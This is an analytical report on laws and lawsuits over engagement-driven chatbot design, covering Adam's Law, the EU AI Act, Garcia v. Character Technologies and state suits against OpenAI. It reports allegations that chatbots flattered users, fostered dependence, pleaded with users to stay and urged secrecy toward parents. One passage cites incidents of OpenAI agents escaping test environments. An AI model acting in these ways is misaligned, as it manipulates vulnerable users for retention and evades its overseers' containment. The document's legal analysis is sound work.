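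Whether Oregon's law covers her assistant may depend on its reminders. An assistant that only answers questions probably falls outside the definition. If it remembers her marriage and sends an unprompted "How did the call with the lawyer go?", it looks more like a companion. Even then, the law would give her little more than a crisis protocol, because the notice is required only if a reasonable person would think the assistant was human.

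California's Adam's Law might protect her incidentally. It requires a company to either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections for children. If her provider chose not to check ages, it would have to turn off memory and notifications, limit her to two hours a day, and take measures to avoid encouraging her to rely on the assistant for emotional support. The provider could lift the limits once it actually knew she was an adult. Most providers will probably prefer to check ages, since the alternative would restrict their adult users too.

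The licensing laws would help her only if the assistant claimed a credential or its provider offered therapy. Illinois's pending bill would do more, because the assistant's memory would trigger the presumption and the provider could not make the assistant plead with her to stay. But it would not cover a lukewarm answer about the divorce support group or biased advice about her $60,000.

None of these laws has an equivalent of a therapist's duty to end treatment that no longer helps. The nearest substitute is the daily limit in Adam's Law, which is based on time spent rather than benefit. A child would exceed it by spending three useful hours on a history project, but not by returning every night for the same 20 minutes of reassurance.

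### European and Chinese rules

The European Union's AI Act protects both adults and children. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

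The ban covers techniques with either the objective or the effect of distorting behavior, so regulators don't always have to prove that a company meant to change what people did. The main obstacle is the requirement of significant harm. The woman might have a case if an assistant talked her into a ruinous investment, but a regulator would struggle to call the harm significant if it deprived her of an hour of sleep a night or made her slightly less likely to join a support group.

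A related provision bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. Loneliness after a separation does not obviously qualify.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed more specific rules for AI services that imitate human personality and engage users emotionally. The draft published for comment would bar providers from making it a design goal to replace users' social lives, control their psychology or induce dependence. Providers would also have to watch for signs of dependence and intervene, remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and not obstruct them from leaving an emotional companion.

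The proposed ban on design goals is closer to a conflict-of-interest rule than anything in the American statutes is, because a regulator could apply it to a training target before anyone proved harm. But a provider could say that its goal was usefulness and that dependence was a side effect. Monitoring users for dependence also means examining their private conversations, which is a serious drawback in a country where the state has wide access to companies' data.

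### Congress and state laws

Congress has several bills on chatbots and children. In October 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and require age verification. It would also require chatbots to tell all users, including adults, that they are neither human nor licensed professionals. In April 2026, Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz proposed the milder CHATBOT Act, which would let parents set time limits and turn off rewards and push notifications. Neither bill would stop a provider from training on an adult's return visits. The draft AI AGENT Act, which addresses agents' loyalty, and the People-First Chatbot Act, which addresses data, would do more for adults.

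Some federal politicians want to override state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and calling for a legislative proposal for a national framework. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and this one specified that the proposal should not override child-safety protections.

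That exception would favor laws like Washington's over bills like Illinois's. Under such a framework, a state that limited its rules to minors would have a good argument for keeping them, but extending them to adults would put that part of the law at greater risk. Legislators who want to protect people like the separated woman therefore have a reason to hesitate, whatever the merits of doing so.

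### The case against these laws

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, published the most direct critique in August 2026. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) accepts that recent suicides and violence show a need for effective rules, but argues that legislators are recycling flawed social media policies. She says policies such as age verification and bans cut children off from useful tools and inconvenience adults. She also says lawmakers should not regulate time limits, promote an "addiction" narrative or "scapegoat sycophancy". She prefers parental controls, digital literacy, research and industry standards.

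Her complaint about inconsistent laws has some merit. Ambrose counted nearly 100 state chatbot bills by August, and even the enacted laws differ. For known minors, Washington requires a notice every hour, while Oregon requires one every three hours. Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) compares the three states' tests for when a company must treat someone as a minor, and no two match. A large provider can follow the strictest rule everywhere, but a small one may struggle to work out which rule is strictest.

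The states are converging on some requirements, though. Eichen and Leong expect largely the same age-estimation methods to satisfy both California and Colorado. Bans on guilt-inducing farewells also need not vary much between states, and companies should be able to comply fairly cheaply, since the wellness app Flourish already did without such farewells.

Age checks are harder to defend. When a device's age signal is unavailable, California's proposed rules would let companies estimate age from a face scan or check a government ID, but not rely on a user's own statement of age. Adults may reasonably dislike having to prove who they are before confiding in a chatbot. Ambrose proposes a child flag that parents can turn on in the device. This requires no data from adults but protects only children whose parents use it. States could avoid much of this dispute by applying the least controversial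 bans to everyone, such as a ban on chatbots pretending to be hurt when a user leaves, because companies could comply without knowing users' ages.

Leaving the matter to parents has a similar weakness. Most of the young people in RAND's survey who had used a chatbot for emotional help had told nobody, and parents can't adjust the settings of an app they don't know about. Parental controls also don't help adults.

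Critics are right to be cautious about claims of addiction. The trials described earlier found modest effects over a few weeks and do not show that chatbots are clinically addictive. A fixed limit of two hours a day is therefore difficult to justify from the evidence. The bans on manipulative techniques, however, do not depend on chatbots being addictive. Counselors likewise may not exploit a client's attachment, even if she could easily stop coming.

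The warning about sycophancy is only partly persuasive. The effects that Cheng and colleagues measured are a reasonable cause for concern, but a ban on "excessive" flattery is vague, and a provider worried about violating it might make its chatbot cold. Requiring providers to test for sycophancy and publish the results would give them a clearer task.

Companies could also challenge some of these laws as restrictions on speech. A ban on falsely claiming a license is fairly safe, because states may generally punish misleading commercial claims. A rule against simulating romance or encouraging emotional reliance is more vulnerable, because it depends on what the chatbot says, and adults have a stronger claim than children to hear it. A limit on using return visits in training might be easier to defend than a list of forbidden sentences, because it would not single out any particular message.

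Other critics think the laws are too weak. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that some supporters of Adam's Law, including the advocacy groups Children Now and Encode, wanted a stronger bill. A company can also easily avoid nearly all of the law's duties by identifying and excluding children. That may be the right outcome for an app that sells romance, but excluding teenagers from a general-purpose assistant would deprive them of a useful tool and leave the provider free to use the same engagement techniques on adults.

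## Lawsuits and enforcement over harmful engagement design

Most of the chatbot statutes are too new to have produced court decisions, so plaintiffs have relied on older law. Families, state attorneys general and one Canadian province have sued chatbot companies, mainly for negligence, defective design and breaches of consumer protection law. These claims can cover some of the conduct that a duty of loyalty would forbid, but plaintiffs must prove different things.

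### What each claim requires

Suppose the separated woman's AI provider compared two versions of its assistant and chose the one that drew more return visits. She talked to that version for eight weeks, slept less and skipped the support group. Her lawyer could consider five kinds of claim.

For a product defect claim, she would have to show that the assistant is a product, that its design was unreasonably dangerous or its warnings inadequate, and that the defect injured her. She would not need to prove carelessness or a bad motive. But courts generally reserve these claims for physical injury and property damage, so loneliness alone would not normally qualify.

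Negligence requires a duty of care, a failure to meet it, and harm that the failure caused. A user who was already grieving and sleeping badly when she first opened the app would have difficulty proving causation.

A deceptive practice is a statement or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. Under the federal test, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and its benefits don't outweigh that injury. A state attorney general can usually sue without proving that any particular user lost money. If a provider had announced that it did not optimize for engagement, release records showing that it did could be enough to prove deception.

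An injury can be substantial if it is small for each person but affects many people. In De Freitas and colleagues' farewell experiment, the most effective message kept people talking 82 seconds longer than a neutral goodbye did. If 10 million conversations a day ended with that message, users would spend almost 228,000 extra hours a day talking. It is unclear whether a court would count that time as an injury. In a 2010 case about fraudulent checks, a federal appeals court counted the time victims spent recovering their money, but those victims had no choice about spending that time.

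An unlicensed practice claim requires proof that the company performed, or claimed to offer, work that the state reserves for license holders. A claim for breach of fiduciary duty requires proof that the company undertook to act for the user and then put its own interest first. Some courts let plaintiffs in fiduciary cases recover the defendant's profits even if they lost nothing themselves, a remedy that would suit conflict-of-interest cases well.

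| Claim | Must the plaintiff prove an injury? | Record against chatbot companies |
|---|---|---|
| Product defect | Yes | Survived a motion to dismiss in *Garcia* |
| Negligence | Yes | Survived a motion to dismiss in *Garcia* |
| Deceptive or unfair practice | Usually not for each user, if a state sues over deception | Survived in *Garcia*; ten states have sued OpenAI |
| Unlicensed practice | Usually not, if a state sues | Pennsylvania and a private plaintiff have sued |
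| Breach of fiduciary duty | Not always | No court appears to have accepted it |

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI in October 2024, eight months after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that he had spent months in an emotional and sexual relationship with one of the app's chatbots. Garcia (2025) told a Senate committee about chatbots designed "to gain trust" and to keep children "endlessly engaged" by displacing their human relationships.

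Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal district court in central Florida refused to dismiss most of it. At that stage she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so she did not decide whether the app had caused Sewell's death.

Judge Conway's ruling on whether Character.AI is a product matters most for engagement design. American courts generally do not treat the ideas in a book as a product. In 1991, a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom guide. Conway treated Character.AI as a product where Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed.

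That distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot. A reminder that the provider schedules for 11 p.m. looks like part of the app, and so does training that rewards return visits. But a character's plea for a user to stay is a sentence that may also result from how the company trained the model. Under Judge Conway's approach, a plaintiff would do better to challenge the training than the plea itself.

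The judge also found that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care, because releasing the app to the public created a foreseeable risk that the company could control. California's Supreme Court had refused to impose such a duty on the pastors in *Nally*, but Character Technologies was a business and had designed the chatbot.

On free speech, the judge wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the model's output is speech. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by a free-speech organization, calls her analysis cursory and points out that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. The criticism has some force, since users read a chatbot's words much as they read anyone else's. But the judge left the question open for a later stage, and she accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech.

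On January 7, 2026, before the case reached a later stage, the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that the agreement covered Character.AI, its two founders and Google, and that the defendants also settled four other cases. CBS News' *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide* reports that the terms were not disclosed.

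After the parties agreed to settle, the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave them 90 days to finalize the settlement or show good cause to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Lawyers were still arguing in February over fees from the pending settlement, according to Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*.

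The settlement left the May 2025 ruling as the main decision in the case. Other judges may find it persuasive, but they do not have to follow it. Garcia did not claim that the company was a fiduciary, so the ruling is about care and honesty.

### Eight states against OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. All but Arizona's are Republicans. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states all allege that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violent attacks.

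Arizona makes the most detailed allegations about engagement. According to Open's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* (2026), the state claims that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to simulate compassion and encourage prolonged use, including by minors. It also alleges that ChatGPT encouraged teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discouraged them from telling their parents, the authorities or friends. Washington's new statute lists encouraging secrecy toward parents as one of eight manipulative techniques, but Arizona must challenge the same conduct under a general consumer law.

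The states' theory that OpenAI won users' trust and then abused it resembles a claim of disloyalty, because a counselor who did the same would break the profession's central duty. Most of the abuse they allege consists of dangerous replies, and OpenAI gains nothing directly from a reply that recommends the wrong medicine. To prove disloyalty, the states would have to show that OpenAI knowingly left the model too agreeable because agreeable models kept users. They do accuse OpenAI of undermining safety in pursuit of profit, which is close to that claim.

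The states may not need to prove so much, because these are mainly consumer protection cases. A state can win by showing that OpenAI misled the public about ChatGPT's safety, much as the SEC accused Schwab of misleading its clients. Arkansas Attorney General Tim Griffin accused OpenAI of telling people in his state that the chatbot was safe when it knew of serious risks.

*Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state filed a 73-page complaint against eight OpenAI companies. Arkansas wants $10,000 per violation and another $10,000 for each violation that hurt an older or disabled person, as well as damages and refunds for users. The total fine would depend on how a court counts violations. A misleading safety page could bring a fine of as little as $10,000 if the court counted it as one violation, or $1 billion if it counted each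 of 100,000 misled users.

Arkansas also wants the court to stop OpenAI from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work, and to ban self-improving models until OpenAI can show that they will act in line with human values. The state is responding to incidents in which OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments, including one in July when agents gained access to servers at Hugging Face, another AI company. Even if the court granted both requests, OpenAI could still choose between versions of ChatGPT based on how often users return.

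Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, explained that the states sued separately so that each could use its own consumer law (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). Nebraska's attorney general also wanted a Nebraska jury to decide what harm Nebraskans had suffered. Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, called it "foolish" to wait for Congress, where he counted more than 150 bills, most of which had not reached a committee vote. But separate suits could lead eight courts to different conclusions about the same product. A national company might then have to follow the strictest order everywhere or build different versions for different states.

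### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders. It had introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, with stricter safeguards on subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders. The company said it would work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company".

The timing of the alleged incidents helps OpenAI. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026), an Associated Press report, notes that all the allegations may concern incidents before August. The states reply that it is far from clear the newer version is any safer. A week earlier, Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, had found that some of its protections did not work as intended. Later improvements would not excuse earlier deception, but they could persuade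 a judge that a sweeping order is less necessary.

OpenAI also says that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on it. The average could be that low even if some teenagers used it heavily. If 95% of teenagers spent 8 minutes a day on ChatGPT and the other 5% spent 140 minutes, the average would be 14.6 minutes. The figures still weaken any suggestion that most teenagers depend on ChatGPT emotionally.

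OpenAI will probably argue in court that people who came to harm were in crisis long before they used ChatGPT. It has already taken a similar position in the lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, the teenager after whom California named Adam's Law. His parents allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to foster psychological dependence. OpenAI denies causing his death and says that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. If that is accurate, it supports the company's claim to have taken some care, but it does not settle whether OpenAI also trained ChatGPT in a way that made him more attached to it.

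### Florida, Texas and other governments

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also sued the chief executive, Sam Altman. The lawsuit's ten counts include deceptive and unfair practices, negligence, gross negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The range of claims gives Florida several ways to win. For example, if a judge rules that ChatGPT is a service and not a product, the strict liability claim could fail while the deceptive practices claim continued. In September, Florida asked the court to halt ChatGPT's development while the case is pending.

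Texas sued OpenAI and Altman on October 23. Its petition contains the clearest allegation about engagement in any of the state suits. Texas alleges that ChatGPT "falsely represents itself as having human emotions" in order "to earn the trust and further engagement of its users," as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT Safety and Minors' Access* (2026).

That allegation includes a false impression, a motive and a benefit to the company. Texas would not have to prove the motive to show that the impression was misleading, but evidence of the motive would make the case much more relevant to conflicts of interest. The state would have to explain how users were misled when most of them know that ChatGPT is a program. It could point out that people who know this still respond to a chatbot's apparent feelings, as many participants in the farewell experiment did.

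Texas is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, a ban on offering ChatGPT to minors in the state, and a requirement that a court-approved independent evaluator clear each new model before Texans can use it. The ban would protect teenagers from engagement techniques by removing their access to all of ChatGPT, including the homework help that OpenAI says most of them use it for.

Ken Paxton, the attorney general who brought the case, is the Republican nominee for a US Senate seat. *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) reported that Elon Musk, whose AI company competes with OpenAI, is supporting Paxton's campaign. Paxton may therefore have a conflict of interest, but this is not evidence that the allegations are false.

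Other cases have less to do with loyalty. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, arguing that a warning to police about the shooter's ChatGPT use could have prevented the attack. Dozens of private suits are pending, and 42 states led by New York are investigating the company's product safety and privacy practices. No chatbot case appears to have reached a jury verdict.

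### Claims of unlicensed practice

Pennsylvania has taken a different approach, accusing Character.AI of unlicensed practice. The theory suits a platform whose characters have presented themselves as therapists, because a state can object to a false credential without showing that it caused a particular injury. Character.AI's bankruptcy need not end such a case, since governments can generally keep enforcing their regulatory laws against a bankrupt company. But they usually cannot collect a money judgment outside the bankruptcy process, and private plaintiffs normally have to pause their suits.

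The argument is harder to make against a general-purpose assistant. *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (CBS News, 2026) reports on a 2026 lawsuit in which a man alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising him on treatment for his mental health struggles, and that this led to a crisis. His allegations raise the question of when health information becomes medical practice. Within one conversation, a chatbot can provide information about depression, as a library book does, and also question the user and recommend a drug, which is practicing medicine when a doctor does it.

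A broad ruling for him could lead providers that fear liability to refuse questions about symptoms, which many people ask chatbots because they can't afford a doctor or want to know whether to see one. The ruling would apply equally to a provider with no retention target. Unlicensed practice claims are about who may give treatment, and they would restrain an engagement incentive only by stopping the conversations where it operates.

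### The social media verdicts

Social media companies have faced the same accusation for longer, and juries have begun to rule on it. In 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for negligently designing addictive platforms. It ordered Meta to pay $4.2 million and YouTube $1.8 million. TikTok and Snap had settled before trial.

A day earlier, a New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties on Meta under the state's Unfair Practices Act. The state had argued that Meta told the public its platforms were safe for children while knowing that they were not. In August, a judge ordered another $567 million in relief, for a total of $942 million. The eight states suing OpenAI are following New Mexico's approach.

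New Mexico's penalty was larger largely because the state could seek up to $5,000 for every violation, while the Los Angeles jury awarded compensatory and punitive damages for harm to one young woman, who had to connect her injuries to the platforms' design. At that maximum, $375 million implies at least 75,000 violations. A provider worried about legal costs would therefore have more reason to fear a state suit over misleading safety claims than a single user's negligence suit, though thousands of negligence suits could also be expensive.

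One negligence verdict is weak evidence of a trend. In August, a teenager dropped another test case before trial, according to Claims Journal's *Teen Drops Lawsuit Against Meta, Google and Snap Ahead of Trial* (2026). The second Los Angeles trial ended during jury selection. Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial* reported Meta's settlement at the end of October, and Snap settled with two plaintiffs the following Monday, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*. Such settlements may bring plaintiffs money, but they give other courts no decision to follow.

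### Meta's settlement with the states

The largest settlement came from a case that states first brought against Meta in 2023. The states alleged that Meta had built endless scrolling, push notifications and recommendation algorithms to maximize the time children spent on its apps, and had misled the public about the harm. The trial began in Oakland on August 18, 2026, and Meta agreed to settle eight days later.

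According to TechSpot's *Meta agrees to pay up to $18 billion to end trial* (2026), Meta guaranteed $12.1 billion over ten years to 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories. It would pay up to $5 billion more if YouTube and TikTok each agreed to pay about $5 billion and adopt similar rules. The $18 billion maximum apparently also includes a separate $1 billion settlement with Texas. The guaranteed sum averages about $1.2 billion a year, roughly 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue, so the changes to its products may matter more than the payments.

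| Feature for teenagers | Agreed default | How it would apply to a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Daily use | Two hours across Instagram and Facebook, excluding messaging and long-form content; one hour if the rivals join | Would need to include messages, since a chatbot conversation consists of them |
| Continuous scrolling | Forced pauses after 15, 60 and 90 minutes | Could pause long conversations, with an exception for a user in crisis |
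| Night | No access from midnight to 6 a.m. | Could cut off someone who has nobody else to talk to |
| Notifications | Off from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school | Would stop late-night reminders at little cost to users |
| Feed | A version without algorithmic recommendations, which parents can make the default | No close equivalent; perhaps a mode trained without engagement signals |

Only a parent can lift the two-hour limit, which counts time across a teenager's accounts. Meta will also hide like counts by default, tighten age checks and ban cosmetic-surgery filters for minors. An independent auditor will monitor the company for ten years. Meta cannot simply drop these terms the way an AI company could drop a promise in its own published principles.

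The settlement leaves Meta's conflict of interest mostly intact. Meta does not have to turn off algorithmic recommendations by default, and it may continue most targeted advertising to teenagers. It can still show them whatever keeps them scrolling during the permitted two hours. Minda Smiley, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, thought the changes did not look "incredibly drastic" and considered the settlement "a win for Meta". She expected critics to say the changes do not go far enough. The limits could still help a teenager who would otherwise scroll until 3 a.m. and go to school without sleep.

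The conditional payment is a useful idea for chatbots. A provider that removes its most engaging features may lose users to one that keeps them, which is partly why OpenAI asks for rules that bind the whole industry. Meta's agreement addresses this by tightening the company's limits only if its main competitors accept similar ones. But this gives Meta a reason to hope they refuse, since it would then keep the $5 billion and the looser rules.

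### Free speech and Section 230

Chatbot companies have two main defenses that makers of ordinary products lack. The First Amendment limits the government's power to punish speech, including through court-awarded damages. Section 230, a federal law from 1996, generally prevents plaintiffs from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided.

Section 230 was a central defense for social media companies because their users write most of the posts. It fits chatbots less well, since the company's own model generates the reply. The law's two sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have said it should not protect generative AI's output. Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 in its motion to dismiss Garcia's case. A companion platform might have a stronger Section 230 defense for a character description that a user wrote, but the model would still have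 produced the conversation.

The two defenses are also hard to reconcile. A company that claims a reply as its own protected speech has to say that it is in some sense the speaker, but to use Section 230 it has to say that the information came from somebody else. It could argue the two in the alternative, as lawyers often do, but a judge who accepted one would have reason to doubt the other.

Plaintiffs try to avoid both defenses by suing over a product's design. In 2021, a federal appeals court let parents sue Snap over a filter that displayed a user's speed, after three young men died in a high-speed crash. The parents claimed that Snap had built a dangerous feature, and their claim did not depend on what anyone had posted. By the same reasoning, a plaintiff could challenge a chatbot's reward for return visits without asking a court to judge any reply.

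In 2023, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal social media cases, ruled that Section 230 barred product defect claims over endless feeds and algorithms that promote addictive use. She also held that the First Amendment barred a product defect claim over the timing and frequency of the platforms' own notifications, because a remedy would change when and how much the platforms spoke. She let claims proceed over weak parental controls, poor age checks and the lack of tools for users to limit their own time.

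A chatbot provider would cite that last ruling to defend its 11 p.m. reminder, "How did the call with the lawyer go?" The message comes from the provider's own system, so a court order to send it less often would restrict when the provider speaks. A plaintiff could reply that a counselor's speech can still create liability. Courts routinely hold professionals liable for bad advice, and a provider that offers something close to counseling should expect some of the same treatment. But the law is unsettled on how far that reasoning extends to a company without a license.

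Challenging the training target seems more promising than challenging the assistant's replies. An engineer who adds retention to a reward model is not telling users anything, and a court could order the company to remove it without approving or forbidding any sentence. The plaintiff would still have to prove that the target caused harm, which probably means proving that it changed the replies, and defense lawyers would then argue that the case is about speech.

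Deception claims avoid most of this difficulty. They concern the company's own statements about its product, so Section 230 gives the company little protection, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. This is a large part of why they appeal to attorneys general. But a company can avoid these claims by promising less about its product.

### The Federal Trade Commission

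In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to answer questions about their companion chatbots. It asked how they test for harm to children and, more directly relevant to conflicts of interest, how they make money from engagement.

The orders are part of a study and contain no allegations of lawbreaking. The FTC does not appear to have published its findings yet. A similar study of social media and video companies took almost four years, from December 2020 to September 2024. If the current study takes as long, the chatbots it covers could be several generations old by the time the findings are published, although the companies' incentives may have changed much less.

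The FTC has since opened what looks like a separate investigation. On October 14, 2026, the day the eight states sued, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands for documents about safety incidents, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny cites. Axios relied on one person familiar with the matter. A civil investigative demand works much like a subpoena and can lead to a lawsuit, but many investigations end without one. Documents about safety incidents may contain nothing about retention targets.

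The study is the better opportunity to learn about engagement incentives. If companies told the FTC which metrics they use to reward replies and approve releases, the agency could describe industry practice without waiting for a user to be harmed. It could also compare those answers with the companies' public promises and bring a deception case against any company that had misdescribed its practices.

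### Why loyalty remains untested

No court appears to have held that a chatbot provider owes its users a duty of loyalty. The main reason may be that plaintiffs have easier claims to bring. A family that has lost a child can describe a dangerous product to a jury more easily than it can establish a new fiduciary relationship, and courts already know how to handle negligence. An attorney general can sue under a statute with fixed penalties. Neither has much to gain from adding an unfamiliar claim that might fail and set a precedent against later plaintiffs.

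The verdicts and settlements are still relevant to loyalty. The Los Angeles jury accepted that a company can be liable for designing a product to hold people's attention, even when nobody forces them to stay. The New Mexico verdict shows that misleading parents about the risks can be very expensive. Neither jury had to decide whether Meta should have put its users' interests ahead of its own, and a company could meet the standards in both cases by taking reasonable precautions and being honest about the remaining risks.

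The pending cases could provide the evidence that a loyalty claim needs. If the suits against OpenAI survive early motions, the states can demand internal messages, test results and records of how the company chose between models. Those documents might show that OpenAI rejected a less flattering model because fewer people returned to it, or that it accepted lower use to reduce sycophancy. Either finding would be more informative than the experiments and company statements available now.

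A better test case for a duty of loyalty would involve an adult who paid for a companion or counseling app, confided in it for months, and could show that the provider had invited her to rely on it. She could argue, as Edna Destefano did about the priest in Colorado, that the provider took on the duty by offering to help. Internal records showing that the provider used her attachment to raise retention would then be evidence of a breach. In a negligence case, the same records would help show only that the provider had been careless, and she would still have to prove how the lost months had harmed her.
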